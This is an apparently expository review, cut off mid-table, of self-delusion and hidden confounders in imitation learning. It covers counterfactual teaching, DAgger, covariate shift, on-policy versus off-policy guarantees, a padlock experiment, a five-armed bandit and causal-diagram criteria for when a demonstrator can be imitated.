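*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model answering a question about a research paper. The model is uncertain who wrote the paper and happens to generate the name "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually know it, so the name now looks like good evidence, and the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

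Ortega and colleagues open with a less convincing example, an imagined conversation with a fast-food assistant. The assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. But it had just said that tacos were on the menu, so its own words support both answers.

Discounting all of a model's own words would go too far. If a model has begun a letter angrily, the anger should count as evidence about what kind of writer it is imitating, just as a first order of tea should count as evidence of a tea drinker. The corrected formula suits facts that don't depend on what the model generates, such as who wrote the paper. But the same sentence can reveal the writer's mood and seem to reveal such a fact, and the formula discounts it as evidence of either.

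Experiments are needed to determine whether real language models make this error and whether further training removes it. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu argues on conceptual grounds that training on human feedback reduces the symptoms without addressing the confounding. One of Esanu's examples is a chatbot that named Wittgenstein as the author of a book about him. A false association between names and titles could produce the same mistake, so the example doesn't establish self-delusion.

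### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A trained network outputs only the final probabilities, so there is no obvious place to delete a factor. Ortega and colleagues instead change the training so that the network learns the corrected probabilities directly. Their method requires an expert and a supply of tasks during training.

1. Draw a task θ at random and reveal it to the expert but not to the model.
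2. Have the model state a probability for each action the expert might take next, and sample its own action from these probabilities. The sampled action goes into the history and into the environment.
3. Ask the expert, who knows θ and sees the same history, what they would do now. Penalise the model by −log of the probability it gave to the expert's answer, then discard the answer. This is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place.
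4. Let the environment respond to the model's action, and penalise the model by −log of the probability it gave to that response. This is factual teaching, because the response did take place.

Training therefore never rewards or penalises the model for the action it took, only for the probability it gave to the expert's answer.

The method works because the model chose its past actions without seeing θ. Given what the model could see, the probability of each action is the same for every θ, so it cancels from the posterior over θ given the history, and only the observations provide evidence about the task. The loss is smallest when the model predicts the average of the experts' behaviour over θ with the corrected weights. In the box example, a model trained this way opens the wrong box in half its practice games and learns to predict the prize with probability 1/2.

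The resulting model has learned the right probabilities only for histories in which it took all the actions and the environment supplied all the observations. In a conversation, either party might write any given word. Ortega and colleagues note that a symbol is, for practical purposes, a different symbol when the model generates it than when the model observes it. Three binary symbols have 2³ = 8 possible histories, but 4³ = 64 if each can come from either source. An interactive language model would have to learn to treat each word correctly both as an observation and as an action.

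The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert also labels situations that the learner has reached. DAgger was meant to correct for unfamiliar situations, and Ortega and colleagues argue that it is less useful when the model already predicts the expert's actions exactly. They argue that when there is a hidden variable, the expert's corrections remain necessary no matter how powerful the model is or how large the dataset. Swamy and colleagues, in their work on unobserved contexts, dispute that account of what the corrections do.

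### Why recordings can't replace the expert

Suppose the expert is no longer available and the model has only recordings to learn from. The model predicts the first recorded action and samples its own. If the two differ, the model can't continue with that recording, because it doesn't show how the environment would have responded to the model's action or what the expert would have done next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because that recording may come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues stress that a shortage of data doesn't cause the problem, which remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence.

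In the box example, the recordings show people opening each box half the time and always finding the prize. Such recordings could come from an expert who knew where the prize was, or from players who chose at random while a host placed the prize in whichever box they had chosen. When the model itself chooses a box, the correct probability of finding the prize is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since the recordings are identical, no training method can determine from them alone which forecast is right.

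Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem. They conclude that it requires assumptions about the hidden variables, but do not work out which ones would suffice. The argument still allows for cases where recordings are enough, such as those of tea and coffee drinkers if someone knows that the hidden variable affects only the orders.

### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested whether a model could lose the delusion without an expert, by training further on games it had played itself. In each game, the player tries to open a padlock with 15 two-position switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five change. The switches start in a random setting, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens as soon as they all match the code.

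The experts in the training games always know the full code, so they flip each wrong switch only once. A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the other five when it plays. Yet after flipping some of the last five switches, it predicts that the lock will open, because the lock always opened for the experts. In a smaller version with three unknown digits, the model predicted success with near certainty after flipping the last three switches in turn, though it had tried only four of the eight combinations.

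The researchers measured the delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the correct probability. A value of zero means the two agree, while being certain of an event whose true probability is 1/4 gives 1.386. They then had the model play, labelled each game a success or a failure by its actual outcome, and trained the model on the results.

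| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which it opened the lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure fell to about an eighth of its former value, even though the model was never shown the code. Douglas and colleagues give a short proof of why this should happen. In the experts' games, the action carries information about the code, so a model that learns what follows each action averages over the codes with weights P(θ | a). In the model's own games, its action is independent of the code, so the same learning procedure averages with weights P(θ), which is correct for an intervention. The proof requires a new hidden value for each game and a real response from the environment.

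The condition about the environment's response resolves an apparent conflict with Ortega and colleagues, who warn that adding a language model's own text to its training data will only confirm its delusions. The padlock games include the lock's response to every guess, but a model's unchecked text includes no such response, so adding it to the training data repeats the model's error.

Success rose by less than one percentage point, so the experiment does not show that losing the delusion makes a model play better. The last five switches have 32 possible settings, and a player who flips each switch at most once passes through at most six of them, or 19%. Both models' success rates were a little below 19%. A player who kept trying new combinations would do better, given enough turns. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the further training encourages this, but there is little evidence of it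 in the success rates.

One reason may be that the further training mainly corrects the model's predictions of what its actions will achieve. Unlike counterfactual teaching, it doesn't provide an expert's advice on what to do next in a game that has gone wrong. The model's only guidance is the label for success or failure, which the researchers set to "success" when they want good play. Setting the label this way causes a separate problem, which Douglas and colleagues illustrate with a three-card game.

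The advantage over random play, 16% against 0.05%, presumably comes mostly from the ten fixed digits, which the model learned from the experts. This supports the paper's suggestion to learn the structure of a task from plentiful recordings and then correct the delusion with a little interaction. However, the researchers built the padlock to produce the delusion, and they don't report results for a model that received the same amount of further training on expert games. They name full-scale language models as the next step.

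### When observations settle the matter

Ortega and colleagues concede that many domains may hardly suffer from self-delusion. If the observations reveal the task, the model's own actions can do little to distort its beliefs. Ortega and colleagues do not measure this, but a variation on the boxes illustrates it. Suppose that before choosing, the model sees a clue that points to the right box with probability c. The pooled model chooses the indicated box with probability c and is then certain of the prize. On average, it overestimates its chance of winning by 2c(1 − c). This error is 0.5 with a useless clue (c = 0.5), as before, and 0.02 with a clue that is right 99% of the time.

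The concession applies only when observations are informative enough and arrive soon enough. Waiting for more observations won't always correct the error. In the bandit, the imitator treats a pull as stronger evidence for an arm than the failure that follows is against it, so an imitator that keeps pulling a bad arm becomes surer of that arm even as it gathers more observations. Ortega and colleagues expect conditioning and intervention to differ most when observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect better ones.

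### When one's own action is real evidence

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* calls inference from one's own actions logically inconsistent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) rejects this as a general rule, arguing that treating one's actions as interventions can be harmful when other agents reason in a similar way. Marcus Hutter, who works on theories of ideal agents, co-authored both this paper and the one by Ortega and colleagues.

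Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds p fixed. It expects 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy. An agent that conditions on its choice expects the copy to match it. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both it and the copy cooperate, and each gets 2 instead of 1.

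The evidence must be strong to have this effect. If the other player's choice matches the agent's own with probability m, cooperation earns 2m and defection 3 − 2m, so conditioning favours cooperation only when m is above 0.75. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Meulemans and colleagues judge an action by what it is evidence for, as in evidential decision theory, while causal decision theorists judge it only by what it causes.

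Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that are uncertain about the whole world, including how they themselves behave. Each possible world combines a policy π for the agent with an environment ν, which may contain other agents. They measure the connection between the two by

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν)) ],

where w is the agent's initial belief. This compares how probable the policy and the environment are together with how probable they would be together if they were independent. If the value is zero for every pair, the agent's actions carry no evidence about its environment, and conditioning and intervention give the same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the value cannot be zero for every pair under a Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting belief that favours worlds with short descriptions. A world in which the agent and its surroundings share some of their program takes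 less space to describe.

Self-delusion and reasoning about one's copy are the same operation under this formula. In the pooled model of the boxes, the policy "open box 1" goes together with the environment "the prize is in box 1". Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the formula includes any such connection, whether or not it comes from similarity between agents. The two cases differ in whether the connection holds for the agent that is now acting. The copy and the agent run the same program, so their choices have a common cause. In the box example, the location of the prize influenced the expert's choice but does not influence the imitator's.

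Their guarantee that an agent's predictions will become accurate reflects this difference. It requires the agent to give some probability to the true world, including the agent as it really is. A model trained only on experts doesn't meet this requirement, because every world it has learned about contains someone who knows where the prize is. If it also considered worlds with an uninformed player possible, it could learn from experience that its own choices aren't evidence about the boxes. The padlock model plausibly learned about such worlds from its own games. Meulemans and colleagues also use conditioning for the practical reason that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. But that doesn't make the conditional probabilities correct for a model trained only on other agents.

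Meulemans and colleagues themselves warn that an agent might start out believing that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards. It would then never depart from that policy, so it would never collect the observations that could correct the belief. They prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy look best to the agent, however poor the policy is.

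## The view that the failure is distribution shift and interaction cures it

Counterfactual teaching works because the model trains on histories it generated itself. Roboticists had trained imitators in much the same way for a decade before Ortega and colleagues proposed the method, and they explained why it worked without mentioning interventions. They held that an imitator fails because its own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, and that training on those situations fixes the problem.

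### How small errors compound

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it later receives. An imitator creates this mismatch through its own mistakes. If a car driven by an imitator drifts towards the kerb, its inputs show the road from an angle that was not in the demonstrations, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound the harm from an imitator's mistakes. Suppose the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the demonstrator encounters, an episode lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The imitator's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε, because a mistake at any step can spoil all the later ones. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is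 100, the total penalty for failing at every step. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε = 1.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the imitator on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

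This is on-policy training, which uses the imitator's own histories, whereas behavioural cloning is off-policy because it uses only the demonstrator's. After enough rounds of DAgger, the excess cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the demonstrator can quickly correct mistakes, but it can be as large as T when one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, and the guarantee is then no better than for cloning.

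### Three regimes of covariate shift

Cloning often works much better than its worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains this by sorting problems into three regimes.

| Regime | Can the imitator's model represent the demonstrator's behaviour? | Does the demonstrator visit every state the imitator reaches? | What is enough to avoid compounding errors |
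| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Many recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | A demonstrator who answers questions |

In the Goldilocks regime, the imitator reaches no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. Cloning's excess cost is then at most TCuε, which can still be large if C is. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that run the imitator in a simulator to see which states it reaches. One version gives extra weight to recorded states that the imitator visits more often than the demonstrator did. If the estimated weights are accurate, this removes the factor C without querying the demonstrator again.

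They suspect that many real problems belong to this regime, but their experiments don't show it. Plain cloning performed nearly as well as the demonstrator on most of the standard simulated tasks they tried, so ALICE had little room to improve on it. They conclude that the field's usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding errors.

### Whether causal confusion is a separate failure

De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder of the current input and the demonstrator's response. Spencer and colleagues also dispute this, because the recordings include the previous state and action, so nothing is hidden. They argue that cloning would learn the right response to each input if it had unlimited recordings of every kind of situation and a sufficiently flexible model. In their view, an imitator relies on the brake light only because its data or model is limited,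 and the resulting errors compound because they affect its later inputs. They concede that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if a confounder were missing from the recordings.

To support this, they cloned demonstrators on seven simulated tasks with and without the previous action as an input. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found that this input did harm, it made little difference to average reward (−105.4 with it and −107.8 without, against −99.6 for the demonstrator). Average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 in Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 in the four-legged Ant, but the results varied too much between runs to be conclusive. They also point out that Wen and colleagues tested a version of their own network without the adversary, and that this plain imitator often did about as well as DAgger. Some of the benefit that others credit to removing a cue may therefore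 come from a better architecture.

More recent evidence supports their emphasis on the model's limits. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) cloned demonstrators that saw the full state of a simulated robot, while the imitator saw only recent images. The cloned policies fell further behind as episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, even after adjustment for episode length and prediction error. The trend was weaker with DAgger. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that episode length had little effect when the imitator could represent the demonstrator exactly.

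The reply depends heavily on the recordings covering every kind of situation. They do in the brake-light example, where enough recordings of the first frame of a stop would teach the right rule. But in the pooled robot data that Xing and colleagues studied, some tasks appeared only in one laboratory's surroundings. More recordings from the same laboratories would never show those tasks in other surroundings, so even a perfect fit to the data would not determine how the imitator behaves there.

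Tagor and colleagues list feedback-driven covariate shift and the copycat problem as variations of one problem. That seems right when the recordings contain everything relevant, because the misleading cue determines which mistakes the imitator makes and the feedback determines how far they spread. The diagnosis still matters in practice, because treating the failure as a copycat problem suggests removing an input, while treating it as covariate shift suggests collecting data in the situations the imitator reaches.

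### When the demonstrator knows more

Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to hidden confounders in their work on unobserved contexts. They use a contextual Markov decision process, in which a context c is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. The context can affect both the rewards and the transitions between states. The demonstrator acts on c and the current state s. The imitator never observes c, but it does observe the whole history h of states and actions.

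An imitator that learns from recordings treats its own past actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them, so it conditions on them when it infers the context c. On-policy training leads it to treat them as interventions instead. These are the two rules of Ortega and colleagues, with c in place of Θ, and Swamy and colleagues use them to explain latching. Because a demonstrator who knows the context acts consistently, any action the imitator takes, even a random one, makes the same action look right at the next step. The imitator needs its history to infer the context, but using that history may lead it to simply repeat itself.

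They also note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an older on-policy algorithm, the direct predecessor of DAgger, with a particular loss function. They therefore agree with Ortega and colleagues on how to collect the demonstrator's corrections, but disagree about why those corrections help. "Distribution shift" is a slightly misleading name for this failure, because the imitator's history can also occur when a demonstrator acts. What that history implies about the context depends on which of them chose the actions.

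### Sharp transitions in a five-armed bandit

Swamy and colleagues compared the two rules on a version of the bandit from Ortega and colleagues. One of the K = 5 arms is correct. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the chosen arm is correct, and is wrong with probability ε_obs. The demonstrator pulls the correct arm with probability 1 − ε_exp and otherwise pulls another at random. Swamy and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps for many combinations of the two error rates. The learners applied Bayes' rule directly instead of training a network, so a shortage of data or a poor architecture can't explain the results.

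The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator at every setting except ε_obs = 0.5, where the signal carries no information. The off-policy learner either matched the demonstrator or failed badly, and a slight change in either error rate could turn one outcome into the other. In one failing case, it kept pulling the arm it had first picked at random, so even after 2,000 steps it was right in only one trial in five.

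Swamy and colleagues do not give a formula for this boundary, but one follows from their set-up. Suppose the off-policy learner keeps pulling a wrong arm. A demonstrator would pull that arm with probability 1 − ε_exp if it were correct, and with probability ε_exp/(K − 1) if a particular other arm were. Each pull therefore raises the log odds of the wrong arm against the correct one by

log[(K − 1)(1 − ε_exp) / ε_exp].

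The signal that follows lowers them, on average, by

(1 − 2ε_obs) × log[(1 − ε_obs) / ε_obs].

The learner stays on the wrong arm if its pulls add more evidence for that arm than the signals remove. With K = 5 and ε_exp = 0.1, each pull adds log 36 = 3.58. When 2% of the signals are false, they remove 3.74 on average, so the learner escapes. When 3% are false, they remove only 3.27, so it stays. The threshold is a false-signal rate of about 2.3%, or about 2.7% if the learner strays to another arm one time in ten.

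This calculation shows when a mistaken belief sustains itself, not how often one forms. A learner that samples from its beliefs, instead of always pulling the most likely arm, may find the right arm before it becomes convinced of a wrong one. The on-policy learner's mistaken belief doesn't sustain itself at 3%, because one negative signal divides its odds for the arm by about 32.

The formula also shows why a better demonstrator can be more dangerous to clone. If the demonstrator errs 40% of the time instead of 10%, each pull is weaker evidence, and the boundary rises from 2.3% to about 10%. Swamy and colleagues observed the same pattern and related it to Spencer and colleagues' ratio C, which is smaller when a careless demonstrator behaves more like an uninformed imitator.

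### What practice guarantees

Swamy and colleagues ask whether the imitation gap per step shrinks to zero as episodes grow longer, so that early mistakes are acceptable if the imitator learns from them. For on-policy training with a demonstrator, they prove that

long-run average gap ≤ H × ε_on(∞).

Here ε_on(t) measures how far the imitator's actions at step t differ from the demonstrator's on the imitator's own histories, ε_on(∞) is its long-run limit, and H bounds the cost of recovering from any single mistake. For off-policy training, they prove only that

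long-run average gap ≤ Σ [ε_off(t) + δ_off(t)], summed over all steps t.

The term ε_off(t) measures the mismatch on the demonstrator's histories, and δ_off(t) reflects what the history has not yet revealed about the context. Because the bound is a sum, early errors count in full however long the episode lasts. A clone that predicts the demonstrator perfectly has ε_off(t) = 0 at every step but can still latch, so the loss in the bandit must come from the early uncertainty, δ_off.

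To show that errors can do lasting harm even as their rate falls to zero, they describe an imitator that steps off a cliff with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t and earns nothing afterwards. Its chance of still being on the cliff after T steps is 1/(T + 1). The published proof counts the loss as if the imitator could fall more than once, so its gap is larger than the rewards allow, but its conclusion that the imitator fails completely is correct. The example has no hidden context and no way back up, so it illustrates irreversible mistakes rather than latching.

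The guarantee for on-policy training requires three things:

- **Identifiability.** The history must eventually reveal what matters about the context, whichever of the allowed policies the imitator follows. For the bandit, the proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every arm occasionally.
- **Recoverability.** H must stay small however long the episode is.
- **Asymptotic realizability.** Some policy that the imitator can represent must eventually match the demonstrator, given enough history. It need not do so at the start.

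A related guarantee covers methods such as GAIL, which practise in the environment but don't need to query a demonstrator. In this theory, practice is essential, and expert advice is only one way to use it.

### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the demonstrator. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the imitator could see whether it was above or below the target. In Ant, the target stayed hidden for 200 steps and then appeared. The researchers trained imitators with and without the last five steps of history.

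History lowered the average reward of cloning on both tasks. It caused no sharp decline for DAgger, and eventually made DAgger better at predicting what the demonstrator would do in the imitator's place. These results fit the theory, but DAgger may have done better with history partly because it had more data. The cloned imitators had 25 demonstrations, whereas DAgger also received labels on 180 further episodes in HalfCheetah and 225 in Ant. A network with more inputs overfits a small dataset more easily. A fairer test would give cloning the same number of labelled episodes.

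### The price of interaction

People find it hard to say, moment by moment, what they would do while someone else controls the car, and Spencer and colleagues call asking them to do so impractical in many settings. Robotics researchers often replace the person with a policy trained in simulation. *PTLD* (2026) notes that, for robot hands, the simulator must then reproduce both the hidden facts the teacher uses and the real sensors the student will have.

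Where such a simulator exists, a teacher can be quick to train. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. Reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) produced a teacher that succeeded over 90% of the time after about eight hours of training when it had the exact positions of the objects, but only about 10% of the time after more than four days when it had just the view from a camera on the wrist.

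Old driving logs come with neither a simulator nor a demonstrator to consult. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) generalises Swamy and colleagues' analysis to several kinds of confounder. Its bound on the total gap again grows with T² when there is no interactive demonstrator.

Interaction also loses its theoretical advantage when mistakes are permanent. Spencer and colleagues describe three small decision problems, in which a demonstrator can undo a mistake in one step, in k steps, or never. DAgger's worst-case performance gap relative to the demonstrator grows with Tε in the first problem, kTε in the second, and T²ε in the third, where it grows as fast as cloning's. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) also reports, in its review of earlier results, that DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning only if the demonstrator can recover from mistakes.

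### Teachers that never have to search

Learning to recover from mistakes isn't enough if the imitator needs skills that its teacher never uses. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a row of doors, one with a reward of 2 behind it and the rest with a reward of −2. The teacher knows the right door and opens it immediately. A student that imitates this teacher opens a door at random, and with ten doors its average reward is −1.6. It would do better to leave them all shut, but the teacher never demonstrates that. Asking the teacher more questions doesn't help, because its answer is always to open the right door. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such teachers "inimitable", because the student can learn only the average of their actions.

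Poddar and colleagues found that DAgger can do worse than cloning even when the student is allowed to try again. Suppose a goal is either ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right. A cloned student picks a direction at random and keeps going, because the teacher always did. DAgger trains the student not to treat its own first step as evidence of where the goal is, so at every step it has an even chance of going left or right. It then takes an average of 100 steps to reach either end, rather than ten. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit, a single pull was enough to test an arm, so this indecision did little harm. When a test takes many steps, latching is useful because it keeps the student on one guess long enough to check it.

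Their method, ASTEROID, keeps this persistence within an attempt and removes the false evidence between attempts:

1. The student makes one or more attempts without knowing the hidden facts.
2. The teacher then performs the whole task under the same hidden facts.
3. The student trains to predict the teacher's actions, given its own earlier attempts and what the teacher has seen so far in this episode.

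With three doors, the student's first choice is right a third of the time. After one failure it chooses between the remaining two, and after two failures it takes the last. When a robot arm had to find and lift a cube by touch alone, the method succeeded about 92% of the time, against about 48% for cloning. Poddar and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include adequate coverage of the student's own histories, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas training on a fixed set of histories can make it grow with the square of that number.

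The results support the claim that interaction matters, but they also show that correcting each action separately can be the wrong way to use it. Even the improved method only guesses the hidden facts and acts on the guess. Its training does not encourage choosing an action purely for the information it would bring, because the teacher never does this.

Another remedy is to change the teacher. *RAIL* (2026) limits the teacher to acting on what the student can also observe. Song and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's movements during training. In simulated walking tasks with noisy motors, students often did better when their teacher had trained with more noise than the students would face. A teacher that must tolerate noise relies less on fine details of the state, so its actions are easier to predict from poor observations.

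### When the context keeps changing or never shows

Swamy and colleagues assume that the context stays fixed, which gives the imitator time to discover it. Song and colleagues study a hidden state that changes at every step, with observations that are unreliable with probability δ. If the state changes predictably, evidence accumulates, and an on-policy student with enough history loses only an amount of order δ, regardless of the episode's length. If the state changes at random, old observations give no information about the current state. In the worst case, the gap between the teacher's behaviour and any student's then grows with δ times the number of steps, however much history the student uses.

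Their experiments followed the same pattern. Without motor noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three walking tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. As they added noise, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and giving DAgger longer histories did not help. So interaction with an informed teacher can be worse than learning without one, even when the student's own mistakes are not the main difficulty.

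If the history never reveals the context, an imitator trained on-policy keeps its initial beliefs about it. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may then fail to improve the student. In the proof, a student must write T identical binary digits but chooses each one at random. For each attempt, the teacher knows the student's last digit in advance and recommends that digit at every position. A student that always followed this advice would succeed. But the earlier digits reveal nothing about the last one, so on the student's own histories the advice averages out to an even chance of 0 or 1. The student already chooses digits this way, so training changes nothing. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a general form of this limit for language models, in which the loss cannot fall below the information that the teacher's choices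 carry about what the student cannot see.

Ordinary cloning would solve the digit problem. If the teacher wrote the strings itself, half would contain only zeros and half only ones. A student trained on them would pick its first digit at random and then repeat it, as the task requires. The teacher's hidden digit affects only its actions, not which strings count as correct, so a model should treat its own actions as evidence, as in the case of the tea and coffee drinkers.

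## The view that a causal diagram decides what can be imitated

The teacher's hidden digit does not harm cloning. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues at Columbia University have built a general theory of when a hidden variable is harmless. The theory uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The diagram shows which variables the imitator can see, but not how strong any influence is or what form it takes. The researchers ask whether the diagram alone is enough to guarantee that an imitator can match the demonstrator's reward.

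### The driver who hears horns

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a human driver who looks only at the road ahead but hears the horns of other cars. The imitator has cameras but no microphone. The variables F, B and S describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn, H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, equals 1 when an odd number of the three equal 1. The right action matches the horn. The driver always takes it, so the driver's average reward is 1.

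An imitator with cameras on all sides can work out F ⊕ B ⊕ S and also scores 1, although it never hears a horn. It doesn't need the demonstrator's inputs if its own carry the same information. Without a side camera, the imitator can't see S, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each action is then right half the time whatever F and B are, so every policy scores 0.5, no matter how many recordings the imitator learns from.

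### Imitability and the π-backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's reward imitable if the recordings determine a policy that reproduces it, whatever mechanisms lie behind the arrows. Formally, the reward distribution P(y) is imitable under a diagram G if there is a policy π that uses only the imitator's inputs, that one can compute from the distribution of the recorded variables, and that satisfies

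P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model compatible with G. Here do(π) means that the imitator's policy replaces the demonstrator's. The recordings don't have to include the reward. The definition asks only for a match, so a perfect imitator of a bad driver is a bad driver.

To decide whether a reward is imitable, one checks whether hidden common causes still connect the action X with the reward Y after conditioning on the imitator's inputs. A set of inputs Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if X and Y are independent given Z once all arrows out of X are deleted. Deleting these arrows removes the action's real effects, so any remaining connection is spurious. Conditioning on a variable closes a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case conditioning opens it. In the horn example, the path X ← H ← S → Y stays open unless the imitator can see S.

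If some set Z passes, cloning from exactly those inputs works, with π(x | z) = P(x | z). The proof is short:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) π(x | z) P(z) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(x | z) P(z) = P(y), summed over x and z.

The middle step replaces do(x) with x, which the criterion permits because, given z, the demonstrator's choice carried no extra information about the reward. Zhang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no set satisfies the criterion, no policy is guaranteed to work in every model that fits the diagram.

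In their own example, drones film a highway from above. The recordings contain the cars' positions and speeds (Z) and each driver's acceleration (X), but not the tail light of the car ahead (L), to which the driver reacts. If the light also affects how well the acceleration turns out (Y), the path X ← L → Y is open, and a clone can do worse than the driver. In one such model, the driver scores 1 and the clone 0.5. If there is no arrow from L to Y, Z is enough for ordinary cloning to match the driver. Both diagrams can produce exactly the same recordings of X and Z because the arrow points to a reward that nobody recorded, so no amount of such data can show whether the arrow exists.

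Imitation may still be possible when the diagram alone cannot guarantee it, depending on the actual probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate step, while a hidden variable influences both action and reward. The demonstrator succeeds with probability 0.82. An imitator that copies the demonstrator's action frequencies would succeed with probability 0.70, but one that always takes action 0 would also reach 0.82, and we can calculate this from the recordings. The calculation requires a record of the reward, or of some other variable that carries all of the action's influence on it.

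### Several actions in a row

With more than one action, the imitator's earlier mistakes affect what it sees later. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion as follows:

1. For each action Xᵢ, choose a set of inputs Zᵢ from what the imitator can see before acting.
2. Redraw the diagram as if the imitator took all the later actions. Cut the arrows into each later action Xⱼ and draw arrows from its inputs Zⱼ instead.
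3. In the redrawn diagram, check that Zᵢ passes the single-action test for Xᵢ, or that Xᵢ no longer influences the reward at all.

They prove that imitation is possible exactly when some choice of inputs passes for every action, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such a choice if one exists.

The exemption for actions that no longer matter can lead to surprising advice. Suppose a driver has heard which of two roads will close, sets the satnav to the other one and follows it. Just before the fork, a barrier comes into view across the closed road. The imitator hasn't heard the announcement, so it sets the satnav at random. If it then follows the satnav, as the demonstrators did, it is right half the time. If it instead trains to predict the turn from the barrier alone, its satnav setting no longer matters and it is always right, even though no demonstrator needed to look at the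 barrier.

The criterion also fits the earlier examples of harmless and harmful hidden variables. The tea and coffee drinkers can be imitated if the imitator uses all its past orders. If the hidden variable is which road is open, imitation fails at the first choice. But the criterion doesn't distinguish an imitator that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 54% of the time, since neither matches the informed driver. It also rules out imitation in Swamy and colleagues' five-armed bandit, where no imitator can match the demonstrator's first pull, although their on-policy learner eventually does as well as the demonstrator.

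The examples so far use mechanisms in which one missing fact makes imitation fail. To test less contrived cases, Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of several small diagrams and cloned the demonstrator from different sets of inputs. The average gap in reward was 0.04% to 0.05% with the inputs their criterion selected, which is no more than sampling noise, and 0.13% to 0.27% with unsuitable inputs. The bias is therefore real but typically tiny in randomly drawn models. The theory identifies where an imitator could lose half its reward, but it doesn't predict the likely loss.

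### The compass and the wind

It may seem safe to give an imitator everything available and let training sort it out. Tagor and colleagues show why this can fail, using a simulated ant robot in a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the ant is facing (O). The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass (W), and both the ant's heading and the wind (U) move the needle. The wind also affects the ant's chance of reaching the goal. This gives the path

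X ← O → W ← U → Y.

The compass is a collider on this path, so the path opens only when the imitator uses the compass.

They also work out a one-step version exactly. An exposed route succeeds in calm weather and fails in wind, and a sheltered route succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good. The demonstrator can't see the wind and takes the route the robot is facing, which is the exposed one a third of the time. In calm weather the compass indicates the route the robot is facing, and in wind it indicates the other one.

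When the compass indicates the exposed route, the demonstrator takes it 60% of the time and always succeeds, because compass and heading agree only when there is no wind. The imitator copies the 60% but doesn't know the heading, so it can't infer the weather from its choice. The wind is blowing 40% of the time when the compass indicates the exposed route. The table gives the probability of success before and after a change in the weather.

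| Policy | Wind 1/4 of the time | Wind 3/4 of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 0.750 | 0.583 |
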